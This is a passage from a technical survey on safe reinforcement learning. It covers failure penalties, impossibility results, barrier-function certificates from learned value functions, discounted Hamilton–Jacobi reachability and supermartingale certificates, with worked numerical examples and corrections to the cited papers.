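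With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula gives the following values. The last column converts $C$ into a single penalty at failure, $C/(1-\gamma)$.

| Steps to failure $H$ | Penalty per step $C$ | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | about 15,000 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 | about 2.3 million |

For comparison, the most reward a policy can collect over an infinite run is 100. A mild penalty is enough if failure follows quickly, but for long delays the required penalty doubles with roughly every 69 additional steps. Massiani and colleagues find the same exponential growth and recommend penalising the earliest event that makes failure certain. For a robot that can fall off a shelf, that means penalising it for going over the edge rather than for hitting the floor.

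A larger discount factor also helps, up to a point. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the penalty per step for $H = 1{,}000$ drops from 23,000 to 1.7. But if staying safe means losing reward, a larger discount factor also gives more weight to those losses. In Massiani and colleagues' shelf example, the robot loses reward for as long as it is on the shelf, except at the far end, and gains reward while falling. With their parameters and a fall lasting one unit of time, the threshold drops from about 59 at a discounting time scale of 0.2 to about 4.2 at 1.5, then rises to 5.4 at 10.

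### What randomness changes

When outcomes are random, the best policy weighs risk against gain. Suppose a shortcut is worth $g$ and leads to failure with probability $q$, and failure costs $P$ in total, counting both the penalty and the reward that the policy can no longer earn. The best policy takes the shortcut whenever

$$g > qP.$$

If the penalty $P$ is 1,000, a gain of 1 justifies any risk of failure below 0.1 percent. A policy that takes a thousand shortcuts, each with a gain of 1 and a 0.05 percent risk, has a 39 percent chance of failing at least once, even though each shortcut was worth taking. Doubling the penalty halves the acceptable risk, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

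A finite penalty can still do something useful if risks can't be arbitrarily small. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, consider tasks without discounting that eventually end, and call a policy safe if it has the lowest possible probability of failure from every state. Let $D$ be the longest expected time until the task ends, and let $\kappa$ be the smallest difference in failure probability that a change of policy can make. Taking an unnecessary risk then gains at most $D(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ and raises the failure probability by at least $\kappa$ from some state, so a penalty above

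$$\frac{D\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{\kappa}$$

makes it a bad bargain. With $D = 100$, $\kappa = 0.001$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this comes to 100,000.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues admit that $D$ and $\kappa$ are hard to estimate, because both involve every possible policy. Their definition, read literally, also makes $\kappa$ zero whenever two different policies are equally risky from every state, a case the theorem doesn't cover. In their four-state example, a smaller penalty that leaves out $D$ was also enough, which contradicts their claim that no smaller penalty works.

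Thomas and colleagues sketch a penalty for random dynamics that should make the best policy reject every action whose risk is at least a limit $\ell$, if a less risky one is available. They assume that each rejected action leads to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $m$. Their inequalities have a solution only if $m\gamma^H$ exceeds $\ell$, but they remark that $m$ can't exceed $\ell$, so no penalty works. The sketch can work only if there is a gap in the risks, so that no action is slightly too dangerous.

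Some specifications deliberately allow a small risk, and penalties work poorly for these. Massiani and colleagues construct a case with two actions, a safe one that earns no reward and a fatal one that does. Under the specification's risk limit, the best policy chooses the fatal action with probability 0.1. The best policy for the penalised reward always chooses the fatal action if the penalty is below 10 and never chooses it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of choosing it is equally good, so training might return any of them.

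### Rewards fixed before the probabilities are known

The penalties above depend on facts about the environment. A learning program usually starts without the transition probabilities, so its designer would like a reward that works whatever they are.

Suppose a controller must choose between two pumps. Pump A fails in the first step with probability 1 percent and otherwise never fails. Pump B fails in each step with probability one in a million. If the specification is that the pump never fails, A satisfies it with probability 99 percent, while B is certain to fail eventually. Let the reward be 1 for each step without failure, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and a penalty $P$ for failing. Pump A is worth $99 - 0.01P$ and pump B about $99.99 - 0.0001P$, so the best policy chooses B. Raising the penalty increases B's advantage, because discounting removes almost all of the penalty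 for B's distant failure but none of the penalty for A's immediate one. A discount factor much closer to 1 would reverse the choice, but for any discount factor, the problem returns if B's failure rate is low enough.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proved that this difficulty is general. It shows that for "reach a goal" and "never fail", no reward and discount factor computed from the states, the actions and the specification, but not from the transition probabilities, guarantee that the best policy for the reward is also the most likely to satisfy the specification. This holds even if the reward may depend on the whole history. The result doesn't contradict the theorem of Massiani and colleagues, which covers only deterministic systems and allows the penalty to depend on the dynamics.

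One solution is to replace the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step. If the reward is 1 until the first failure and 0 afterward, the average equals the probability of never failing, so pump A scores 0.99 and pump B scores 0. Alur and colleagues show that this works for both kinds of specification. They track whether a failure has happened with a reward machine, a reward function with a small internal memory.

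But the average is extremely sensitive to the probabilities. If B's failure rate were exactly zero, B would be the better pump, but at one in a trillion its score is 0. After $n$ steps without a failure, the rate may still be as high as $3/n$, so no fixed amount of data is enough to choose between the pumps. Alur and colleagues derive from this that no learning algorithm for safety specifications can have a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. An algorithm with this guarantee would, with high probability, output only a limited number of policies that are noticeably worse than the best. The limit may depend on the size of the MDP and the required accuracy, but not on the transition probabilities.

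In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Yang, Littman and Carbin proved a broader result at about the same time, covering all of linear temporal logic. A formula is learnable in this sense if and only if its truth is always decided within a fixed number of steps. A designer can therefore ask for a million steps without failure instead of an infinite number, or accept a weaker guarantee. Some algorithms have PAC guarantees for infinite runs, but they require prior knowledge about the transition probabilities. The impossibility results also don't apply to a designer who computes the policy from an exact model.

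### Which specifications a reward can express

Specifications such as "return to the charging station again and again" are harder to translate. Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine with long-run averages works for this specification in all environments if the machine's only input is whether the vehicle is at the station. They left open whether a machine built for the particular states and actions could work. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) showed that it can, and gave a construction for every specification in linear temporal logic. It also proved that without memory, no general translation into average rewards exists, even if the designer knows every transition probability. For example, if the task is to visit a petrol station exactly once, the right reward for a visit depends on whether there has already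 been one.

Other researchers had translated such specifications into discounted rewards. According to Alur and colleagues, the best of these translations are correct if the discount factor is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the unknown probabilities. As with the penalty threshold, a suitable value exists, but the designer can't compute it.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues approach the question from the other side. They start from what a designer wants, which may be a set of acceptable policies or a ranking of policies or runs, and ask whether a reward without memory can express it. Here is a case where it can't. A robot moves back and forth between two rooms and presses button A or button B in each. The designer wants it to press different buttons in the two rooms. Each policy's value is the sum of what it earns in the first room and what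 it earns in the second:

$$V_{AB} + V_{BA} = (x_A + y_B) + (x_B + y_A) = V_{AA} + V_{BB}.$$

The two acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a ranking of the same form and shows that both reward machines and linear temporal logic can express it. It also gives two rankings that ordinary discounted rewards can express, one that long-run averages can't and one that linear temporal logic can't. In the first example, both policies take the same action infinitely often and every other action at most once, so the actions that distinguish them don't affect the average.

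The rule "never enter these states" avoids the button problem because it concerns individual states, not combinations of choices. The rule "never press the same button twice in a row" does concern combinations, but the designer can turn it into a rule about individual states by adding the last button pressed to the state.

### The policy that training finds

All these theorems are about the best policy, but training usually finds one that is only good. How much this matters for safety depends on how much a failure reduces the total reward. Let the reward be 1 for each step without a crash and let $\gamma = 0.99$, so the best possible value is 100. A policy that is certain to crash after 459 steps still scores above 99, because discounting makes everything after that point worth less than 1. Adding a penalty of 9,900 for crashing makes the loss from a crash a hundred times as large. Even then,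 a policy can score above 99 if it is certain to crash after 917 steps, or if it has a probability of just under 1 in 10,000 of crashing immediately.

A developer who knows that a policy is within 1 percent of the best therefore knows only that it is unlikely to crash soon. Alur and colleagues also have a general theorem. For any method that turns safety specifications into discounted rewards one step at a time, without knowing the transition probabilities, there are environments where even policies arbitrarily close to the best for the reward are far from the best for the specification.

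The gap is easy to see in experiments. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach goals among hazards, and each collision ended the run with a reward of −1. They tried three standard methods, two of which are designed to keep a separate cost below a limit, here set to zero. With all three, the robot learned to collect a lot of reward but kept colliding. The researchers' own method, which estimates the necessary penalty during training from the highest and lowest values seen so far, sharply reduced collisions, but the robot also collected less reward. Massiani and colleagues cite a more favourable result, though also not a guarantee, from an earlier benchmark on similar tasks, where training with penalties did find policies that met the constraints.

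A developer also can't close the gap simply by raising the penalty. In a small grid world with lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that low penalties led to unsafe policies and high ones slowed learning. Thomas and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in simulated walking and running robots, where larger penalties reduced falls and other violations during training but also slowed progress on the task.

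Their algorithm had far fewer violations than the methods they compared it with, but it still had some. Their safety theorem doesn't cover the algorithm, because the theorem requires the policy to plan for the worst next state that a learned model allows. In practice this made the robots too cautious to explore, so the algorithm averages over the model's predictions instead.

The proof by Massiani and colleagues requires the penalty to lower the values of irrecoverable states without changing those of recoverable states. In a neural network, the same parameters determine both, so lowering one can change the other. Massiani and colleagues say their analysis no longer holds in this case, and they leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees that the resulting policy is safe.

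## When the best value function marks out the safe states

A large enough penalty can make the best policy safe, but the resulting values still combine task reward with the penalty, so a state's value alone doesn't show whether failure is avoidable. Tan and colleagues remove the task reward. As in the vehicle example, a step that ends outside the unsafe set earns 1, and a step into the unsafe set earns 0 and ends the run. A state's value is then a discounted count of the steps before failure, and the designer can work out in advance which values mean the system can stay safe forever.

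### The gap between recoverable and irrecoverable states

Like the earlier penalty theorem, this one assumes deterministic dynamics and a limit, here called $H$, on the number of steps from any irrecoverable state to failure. From a recoverable state, some policy never fails and earns 1 at every step, so

$$V^*(s) = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

Now take an irrecoverable state from which the best policy can hold off failure until step $k$. That policy earns 1 for $k-1$ steps and 0 for the last one, so

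$$V^*(s) = \frac{1-\gamma^{k-1}}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{1-\gamma^{H-1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Unsafe states are worth 0. Between the best irrecoverable state and the recoverable states there is a gap that contains no values, and the designer can put a threshold $R$ there:

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{H-1}}{1-\gamma} < R \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

Then $h = V^* - R$ is a barrier function. It is negative on unsafe states because $R$ is positive. If $h(s) \ge 0$, then $V^*(s)$ is above the value of every irrecoverable state, so $s$ is recoverable. Some action therefore leads to another recoverable state, which has the same value, so $h$ doesn't fall and the condition holds for every $\alpha$.

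For the vehicle with $\gamma = 0.9$, the 40 recoverable states have value 10, (2,3) has value 1, and the other three irrecoverable states have value 0. Any $R$ above 1 and up to 10 therefore separates the recoverable states from the irrecoverable ones. With $R = 5$, the function $V^* - R$ is 5 on the recoverable states and negative on the other four, so it proves as many states safe as any barrier function can.

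Tan and colleagues write $\gamma^k$ where the definitions give $\gamma^{k-1}$, which wrongly counts a reward for the fatal step. Their formula would give (2,3) a value of 1.9. The error is harmless because it only overstates the value of irrecoverable states, which makes the required threshold higher than necessary.

The proof requires the run to end at failure. If the vehicle could bounce off the wall and carry on, it would lose only a single reward in a crash, and a state just before an unavoidable crash could be worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Random dynamics would also give some states values inside the gap, because a state with a tiny risk of failure is worth almost as much as a recoverable one.

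The resulting certificate does not show when danger is approaching. Both (10,0), where the vehicle is parked far from the wall, and (3,3), where anything but full braking is fatal, have a value of 10. The braking-distance function from earlier assigns them 10 and 0, respectively.

### How much error the theorem tolerates

Nobody has the exact $V^*$ of an interesting system, so Tan and colleagues prove a second theorem for a learned function $V$ that differs from $V^*$ by less than $\varepsilon$ at every state. Recoverable states then score above $1/(1-\gamma) - \varepsilon$, and irrecoverable ones score below their own maximum plus $\varepsilon$. A threshold still fits between them if $\varepsilon$ is less than half the gap. With the printed formula for irrecoverable states, this condition is

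$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma^{H}}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

Like the penalties in the previous section, the tolerance depends exponentially on how long the system can delay failure.

| Longest delay $H$ | Tolerance at $\gamma = 0.99$ (highest value 100) | Tolerance at $\gamma = 0.999$ (highest value 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.2 | 495 |
| 100 | 18.3 | 452 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 303 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 184 |

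Tan and colleagues call the bound very permissive, and for $H = 10$ it is, but their figure of about 47 doesn't follow from their theorem. With an error of 47, irrecoverable states could score up to 56.6 and recoverable ones as little as 53, so no threshold would separate them. The expression printed next to the figure has $1-\gamma^H$ in place of $\gamma^H$ and comes to 4.8. For a robot that can stagger for 500 steps before an unavoidable fall, the same discount factor allows an error of a third of one percent of the highest value. A discount factor closer to 1 allows a larger error, but the network then has to learn sums that reach much further into the future.

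The tolerance also shrinks if the designer wants more than bare safety. Errors make $h$ fluctuate by up to $2\varepsilon$ from one recoverable state to the next, and the barrier condition allows it to fall only by a share $\alpha$. The theorem therefore requires

$$\alpha \ge \frac{2\varepsilon}{\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon - R}.$$

At the edge of the tolerance, this forces $\alpha$ up to 1. The experiments used $\alpha = 0.1$, $R = 50$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, for which the theorem covers errors of at most 2.6. Setting $R = 50$ also makes an assumption about the system, because the threshold would count a state as safe if the vehicle or robot can hold off failure from it for 70 steps, which gives a true value of 50.02.

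In a continuous state space, an ordinary neural network can't satisfy the theorem's premise, because its output changes continuously with the state. Along any path from a recoverable state to an unsafe one, the output passes through every value in between. But if the error were below the tolerance everywhere, no state could have an output in the middle of the gap. So however long the network is trained, its error must reach at least half the gap somewhere near the boundary. The function $V - R$ may still be a valid barrier function, but somebody has to check that directly.

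### Five networks with good returns

Tan and colleagues did such a check on CartPole by sampling. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. A state is unsafe if the cart is 2.4 units or more from the centre or the pole leans by 12 degrees or more. They trained deep Q-networks for two million steps. A deep Q-network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The largest $Q(s,a)$ over all actions serves as $V(s)$.

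They compared five variants, each with five random seeds. The plain variant was an ordinary network. The bounded variant limited its output to the range from 0 to 100, where the true values lie. The supervised variant added a training term that pushed the value towards 0 on sampled unsafe states, which the system otherwise hardly visits. The fourth variant was both bounded and supervised. These four started their training runs from unusually diverse states. The fifth matched the fourth but used the standard starting states.

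| | Plain | Bounded | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return (maximum 500) | 493 | 500 | 465 |
| Average Bellman error | 2.43 | 2.09 | 0.96 |
| Validity | 0.476 | 0.752 | 0.603 |
| Coverage | 0.767 | 0.477 | 0.595 |

During training, the greedy policies of all five variants reached the maximum return. The Bellman error, which is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, predicted the quality of the certificate no better than the return did. The supervised network had the lowest return of the three in the table but a better certificate than the plain network. Its Bellman error was less than half that of the bounded network, yet its certificate was worse. Validity came close to 100 percent only when both changes were combined. More diverse starting states mainly increased coverage.

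The validity figures make the functions look better than they are, because a state where $h$ is negative can't violate either condition. Every violation therefore lies among the states with $h \ge 0$, which the function marks as safe. If both measures refer to the same sample, the plain network's function violated a condition at about two thirds of the states it marked as safe (52 of every 77), and the bounded network's at about half.

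On the other hand, not every violation is dangerous. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a state counts as a violation if every action lowers $h$ by more than a tenth, even if $h$ stays positive. The test was also stricter for the bounded networks than for the plain ones. For the bounded networks, Tan and colleagues used the raw output before squeezing as $h$, and gave a lemma to show that this rescaling preserves barrier functions, but the proof applies an inequality in the wrong direction when $h$ falls. If the value drops from 95 to 91, for example, its distance from the threshold of 50 shrinks by 9 percent, which passes the test, but the raw output drops from 2.94 to 2.31, or 21 percent, which fails. The bounded networks did better despite the stricter test, so the comparison with the plain ones still holds.

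### Filtering actions by their learned values

The network can also be used to check another policy's actions. Tan and colleagues allow an action if $Q(s,a) \ge R$ and otherwise replace it with the action that has the highest $Q$. A barrier filter usually needs a model of the dynamics to compute where an action leads, but the $Q$-function already accounts for this.

With exact values the filter is safe from every recoverable state. A safe action is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. A fatal action earns one reward more than the irrecoverable state it leads to would earn by itself, so its value is at most

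$$1 + \gamma\,\frac{1-\gamma^{H-1}}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1-\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}.$$

This printed bound was one step too high for states, but it is exactly right for actions. At (5,2), braking and holding speed are both worth 10, while accelerating to (2,3) is worth 1.9. A filter with $R = 5$ lets the vehicle hold its speed there but not accelerate.

Tan and colleagues tested the filters on a policy that picks actions at random, with 100 episodes for each network. With the plain network as the filter, the random policy lasted only about 9 steps, despite that network's high return. With the bounded and the supervised networks, it lasted an average of 21 steps, with large differences between seeds. The variants with the highest validity made the best filters, but none kept every episode safe. Tan and colleagues attribute this to having checked only sampled states. Filtering a random policy is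 also an unusually hard test, because random actions keep driving the system into states that a good policy avoids.

They then tested three simulated walking and hopping robots, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Here they trained the networks only on recorded runs, relabelled with the 0–1 reward, so training caused no new falls. A random policy without a filter usually lasts at most 30 steps on these robots. The filters lengthened the runs, and those trained on recordings of random behaviour did best on two of the three robots, ahead of filters trained on expert runs. This makes sense, since expert recordings contain few of the states that random actions lead to. The researchers measured only how long the runs lasted and left a formal check of these certificates to future work.

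These robots have continuous actions, so a separate policy network has to search for the best one. If that policy is imperfect, its value is below $V^*$, and the filter becomes more cautious. This restricts the robots' movement but doesn't make them less safe, as long as the value estimates for the policy are accurate.

Later work has varied this approach. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) treats a state as safe if the discounted sum of a non-negative safety cost under a given policy is below a threshold. Such a filter may leave no permissible action, so the method adds a second filter that stays close to a policy already known to be safe. *From Learning to Safety* (2025) learns a barrier function of both state and action, again so that the filter needs no model, and derives safety guarantees that allow for some learning error. The method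 was tested in simulations of vehicle control.

### The worst margin instead of a sum

Control engineers have long used another value function for safety, which doesn't add up anything. In Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, the designer chooses a margin $g(s)$ that is negative exactly on the unsafe states, such as the distance to an obstacle. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin that the system will ever have from there, if it acts so as to keep this minimum as large as possible. *CrossSafe* (2026), a recent work on safety filters for robots, uses it in the form

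$$V(s) = \min\left\{g(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\right\}.$$

For the vehicle with $g = d$, the best action is to brake fully, and the distance is smallest when the vehicle stops. The safety value is therefore $d - v(v-1)/2$, the braking-distance function again. The safety value is a barrier function in general, as *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out. The equation makes $V$ at most $g$, so $V$ is negative on unsafe states. It also makes $V(s)$ at most the value of the best next state, so some action keeps $V$ from falling. The proof needs no bound $H$, and unlike the 0–1 value, the safety value shows how much margin is left.

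This value function is hard to learn because its equation can have more than one solution. Suppose the vehicle is parked at distance 10 and can't start again. The equation becomes $V = \min\{10, V\}$, and every number up to 10 satisfies it, so a training method that starts with an estimate of 3 would leave it unchanged. The ordinary Bellman equation doesn't have this problem because it is a contraction. Each update shrinks the largest difference between two estimates by the factor $\gamma$, so all estimates approach a single solution.

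Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, restored this property with a discount factor:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\left\{g(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\right\}.$$

One can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues after each step. For the parked vehicle, the only solution is now 10. Standard methods such as Q-learning can solve this equation from experience. Fisac and colleagues checked the results against analytic and numerical solutions. They also learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions, far more than grid-based methods can handle.

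### When discounting hides a failure

The discounted value is no longer a barrier function in general. Let $\gamma = 0.99$, and take a state with margin 1 whose best next state has value −0.005. Then

$$V(s) = 0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times (-0.005) = 0.00505.$$

The state's value is positive, so the usual rule labels it safe, even though the rule labels every possible next state unsafe. With margin 1, this happens whenever the best next value is between about −0.0101 and 0.

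Such errors can add up over a long run. If the margin is 1 outside the unsafe set and −1 inside it, a state where failure has occurred has value −1. When failure is certain, each earlier step has value $0.01 + 0.99V$, where $V$ is the value one step later, so the value $n$ steps before failure is $1 - 2 \times 0.99^n$. This is positive from $n = 69$ onwards, so a system that will certainly fail in 69 steps gets a safe label. The value is even higher when the failure is further away.

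With these two-valued margins, the discounted safety value is a rescaled version of Tan and colleagues' value function, apart from a one-step difference in counting. A discounted safety value of zero corresponds to their threshold of $1/(2(1-\gamma))$, which is 50. A designer who knows $H$ can correct both functions by raising the threshold. With a graded margin such as distance, raising the threshold would also remove the safe label from recoverable states close to the boundary, because their values are small too.

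Discounting can overestimate the true safety value but never underestimate it, because the first term of the discounted equation uses the present margin, which is never smaller than the worst future one. The states classified as safe therefore include every recoverable state, but may also include some irrecoverable ones.

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true safety value, but the contraction weakens. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes learning a barrier function online in this way as an open challenge, because no single $\gamma$ gives both an accurate solution and a strong contraction. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026), which Fisac co-wrote, uses the 2019 equation to cap the task reward a policy can count, so that one value function covers both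 task and safety. Rao and colleagues note that the sign of the safety value gives the safe set only in the limit $\gamma \to 1$. In their tests with neural networks, violations were close to zero.

### Later corrections

*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the 2019 discounting as an ad hoc insertion. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, likewise object that it changes what the value means. In their version, which builds on earlier work by Choi and colleagues, the discount multiplies the margin itself. They work in continuous time and mainly treat the task of reaching a target, but for avoiding failure in discrete steps the same idea gives

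$$V(s) = \min\left\{g(s),\ \gamma \max_a V(f(s,a))\right\}.$$

Multiplying a value by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so in the example above, the state with margin 1 now gets the value $0.99 \times (-0.005)$, which is correctly negative. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their equation is a contraction. In their numerical experiments, the boundary between positive and negative values matches that of standard Hamilton–Jacobi solutions.

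The correction is exact when the values are exact, but over an infinite horizon, small errors can hide the difference between recoverable and irrecoverable states. A margin discounted forever shrinks to 0, so every recoverable state has the value 0. A state that must fail in $n$ steps with margin −1 has the value $-\gamma^n$, which is −0.0066 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $n = 500$. To distinguish this value from 0, a network needs about the same relative precision as in the theorem of Tan and colleagues, because the gap between recoverable and irrecoverable states still shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ with each additional step before failure.

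In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) try to control training stability and accuracy with separate parameters. For each update, they draw a random number of steps $n$, with an average of $1/(1-\lambda)$, and take the worst margin observed over those steps. They include the network's estimate for the state after step $n$ only with probability $\delta^n$. Any $\delta$ below 1 makes the update a contraction, and as $\lambda$ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted safety value. At any fixed setting, though, an update that leaves out the estimate ignores everything after step $n$, so the error is again towards labelling unsafe states as safe.

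They tested the method on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, in simulation and on hardware. They used the learned value to predict whether a walking robot would lose its balance or collide with an obstacle under its existing policy. The method found the boundary of the safe set and estimated the margin more accurately than a baseline that used the 2019 equation with $\gamma$ rising from 0.9 to 0.99. The labels treated as ground truth in this comparison were estimates, because the researchers assumed that a robot still safe at the end of a recording would remain safe.

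Another way around the problem is to reward the system for reaching a safe set instead of for surviving. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value that gives a single reward when the system first reaches a base set, provided it has not violated a constraint on the way. Discounting lowers the reward for late arrivals but leaves it positive, so a policy succeeds from the same states with and without the discount. Suppose the base set for the vehicle consists of the parked states, and the discount factor is 0.9. From (3,3) the vehicle needs three steps to stop, so the state has value $0.9^3 = 0.729$, the lowest of any recoverable state. All four irrecoverable states have value 0. The gap between recoverable and irrecoverable states now depends on how quickly the system can reach the base set rather than on how long it can delay a failure. This helps with a robot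 that can stop within a few steps but may stagger for hundreds before it falls. However, the designer must already know a set of states in which the system can remain safe.

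## When a policy's own value function proves its specification

Tan and colleagues derive their certificates from the optimal value function of a deterministic system. Abate and colleagues instead start from whatever policy the developer has and ask what they can prove from that policy's value function, even if the system is stochastic. Their theorems also allow continuous states and cover every specification in linear temporal logic.

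The other ways of finding such certificates are slow. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy used a solver to search for polynomial certificates about a gambler's fortune, a single whole number. With polynomials of degree 2, the computation took 9 seconds and proved that the gambler goes broke with probability at least 0.38. With degree 5, it took 88 seconds and raised the bound to 0.62. The true probability is 0.67. Reinforcement learning programs already estimate value functions for systems with dozens of variables, so a certificate that is also a value function might be easier to find.

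### Running a specification alongside the environment

A specification can depend on the past. Suppose the vehicle must touch the wall at some point and never crash. Its present distance and speed don't show whether it has already touched the wall. The standard solution is to record this with an automaton, a machine with a few internal states that changes state according to what happens in the run. Here it needs three states. It starts in "waiting", moves to "arrived" when $d = 0$, and moves to "crashed" after a crash and stays there. A run meets the specification exactly when the automaton spends only finitely many steps in "waiting" or "crashed". This condition is a Streett pair, with those two states in $A$ and nothing in $B$.

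The product combines the environment and the automaton into one system whose states are pairs $(s,q)$ of an environment state and an automaton state. The environment state changes with its usual probabilities, and the automaton state follows a fixed rule, so the automaton adds no randomness. The same policy may succeed from one start and fail from another. If a vehicle always brakes, then from (3,3) it touches the wall and stops there, so the automaton remains in "arrived". From (5,2) it stops at distance 4, so the automaton never reaches "arrived".

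Some specifications need several Streett pairs. Each pair then gets its own reward, value function and certificate, and the policy meets the specification if all the certificates pass.

### Rewarding the end of the obligation

The first reward design pays 1 in every state of a set $U$ and 0 everywhere else. $U$ contains all of $B$, along with every state from which the policy never visits $A$ or $B$ again. In a state of the second kind, the policy has nothing left to do for this pair. The theorem has four premises:

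1. The system starts in a set $I$ and never leaves it, both with probability one.
2. From every state in $I$, the system reaches $U$ with probability one.
3. From every state of $I$ that is in $A$ but not in $B$, the expected number of steps to $U$ is at most some constant $\bar H$.
4. The reward is the one just described, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

Then $W = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - V^\pi$ is a Streett supermartingale with $I$ as its supporting invariant.

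The main step is to show that the value rises on average as the system approaches $U$. Abate and colleagues prove this by comparing the times at which two successive states reach $U$, but it also follows directly from the Bellman equation. Let $m(s)$ be the average value one step after $s$. Outside $U$ the reward is 0, so $V^\pi(s) = \gamma\,m(s)$. The average rise in a single step is then

$$m(s) - V^\pi(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,V^\pi(s).$$

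The right-hand side is never negative, so $W$ never rises on average outside $U$. At the states in $A$ but not in $B$, it must also fall by at least a fixed $\varepsilon$, which means that $V^\pi$ must stay above some positive number there. Premise 3 ensures this. If the system needs $\tau$ steps to reach $U$, it earns at least $\gamma^\tau$. The average of $\gamma^\tau$ is at least $\gamma$ raised to the average of $\tau$, because $\gamma^\tau$ is a convex function of $\tau$ (this is Jensen's inequality). So $V^\pi(s) \ge \gamma^{\bar H}$, and $W$ falls by at least

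$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{\bar H-1}.$$

$W$ also passes the two remaining checks. No policy earns more than 1 per step, so $V^\pi$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $W$ is never negative. Once the policy is in a state from which it never visits $A$ or $B$ again, it earns 1 at every step, so $W$ is 0 and stays 0.

The same equation shows where the conditions on $W$ fail for a policy that violates its specification. With exact values, only the condition at states in $A$ but not in $B$ can fail. In a finite system, it fails exactly where $V^\pi$ is 0, meaning the policy can no longer reach $U$. A classical theorem by Orey, which Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues use as a starting point, has a similar form. If the probability of returning to $B$ is at least some fixed positive number from every state in $A$, the system satisfies the pair almost surely.

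### From 100 to rest in seven steps

Abate and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a number $x$ that starts at 100. At each step the policy halves $x$, and a random disturbance changes it by at most 0.1. The specification requires that $x$ never fall below −1 and that it eventually settle between −1 and 1. The automaton has one state each for "not yet settled", "settled" and "failed". In the Streett pair, $A$ contains the "not yet settled" and "failed" states and $B$ is empty, so $U$ consists of the settled states.

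Without noise, the seventh step brings $x$ to 0.78. Noise can shift $x$ by at most 0.2 in total, because each step halves the effect of earlier noise. So $x$ is still above 1.3 after six steps and below 1 after seven, for any noise sequence. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the settled states have value 100, and a state $n$ steps away has value $100\gamma^n$.

| Step | $x$ without noise | $V^\pi$ | $W = 100 - V^\pi$ |
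|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 93.21 | 6.79 |
| 1 | 50 | 94.15 | 5.85 |
| 2 | 25 | 95.10 | 4.90 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 97.03 | 2.97 |
| 6 | 1.56 | 99.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 100.00 | 0.00 |

$W$ is roughly the number of remaining steps, with later steps weighted slightly less. The smallest decrease is the first one, $\gamma^6$ or about 0.94. The general formula guarantees a much smaller decrease because it allows for the system earning 1 only once, whereas here the system stays in $U$ and keeps earning 1.

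The figure of seven is correct if the automaton registers a position as soon as $x$ reaches it. In the product that Abate, Giacobbe and Roy define, the automaton reads the state that the system is leaving, so it lags one step behind. The settled states are then eight steps away, and the smallest decrease is $\gamma^7$. The example's invariant limits $x$ to 0.9 in the settled states, which fits only the eight-step count, since $x$ can be as high as 0.98 after seven steps. The certificate is valid with either timing if the invariant is adjusted to match.

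### A reward for certifying may be wrong for training

The first design is simplest when the specification is to visit a target set again and again. $A$ then contains all states, no state is free of further obligations, and the reward is 1 in the target set. Many methods for training policies already use specifications in this form. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, describe the automaton behind it, some of whose moves the policy chooses as extra actions.

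They also note that this reward with a constant discount factor is flawed as a training objective. Suppose a robot must return to its charging station repeatedly. Under one policy, it visits the station every 100 steps forever. Under another, it stays there for 50 steps and then breaks down permanently. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first policy has a value of about 1.6 and the second about 39.5, so training would favor the second, which violates the specification. But the first policy's value function is still a valid certificate, because the theorem does not compare policies.

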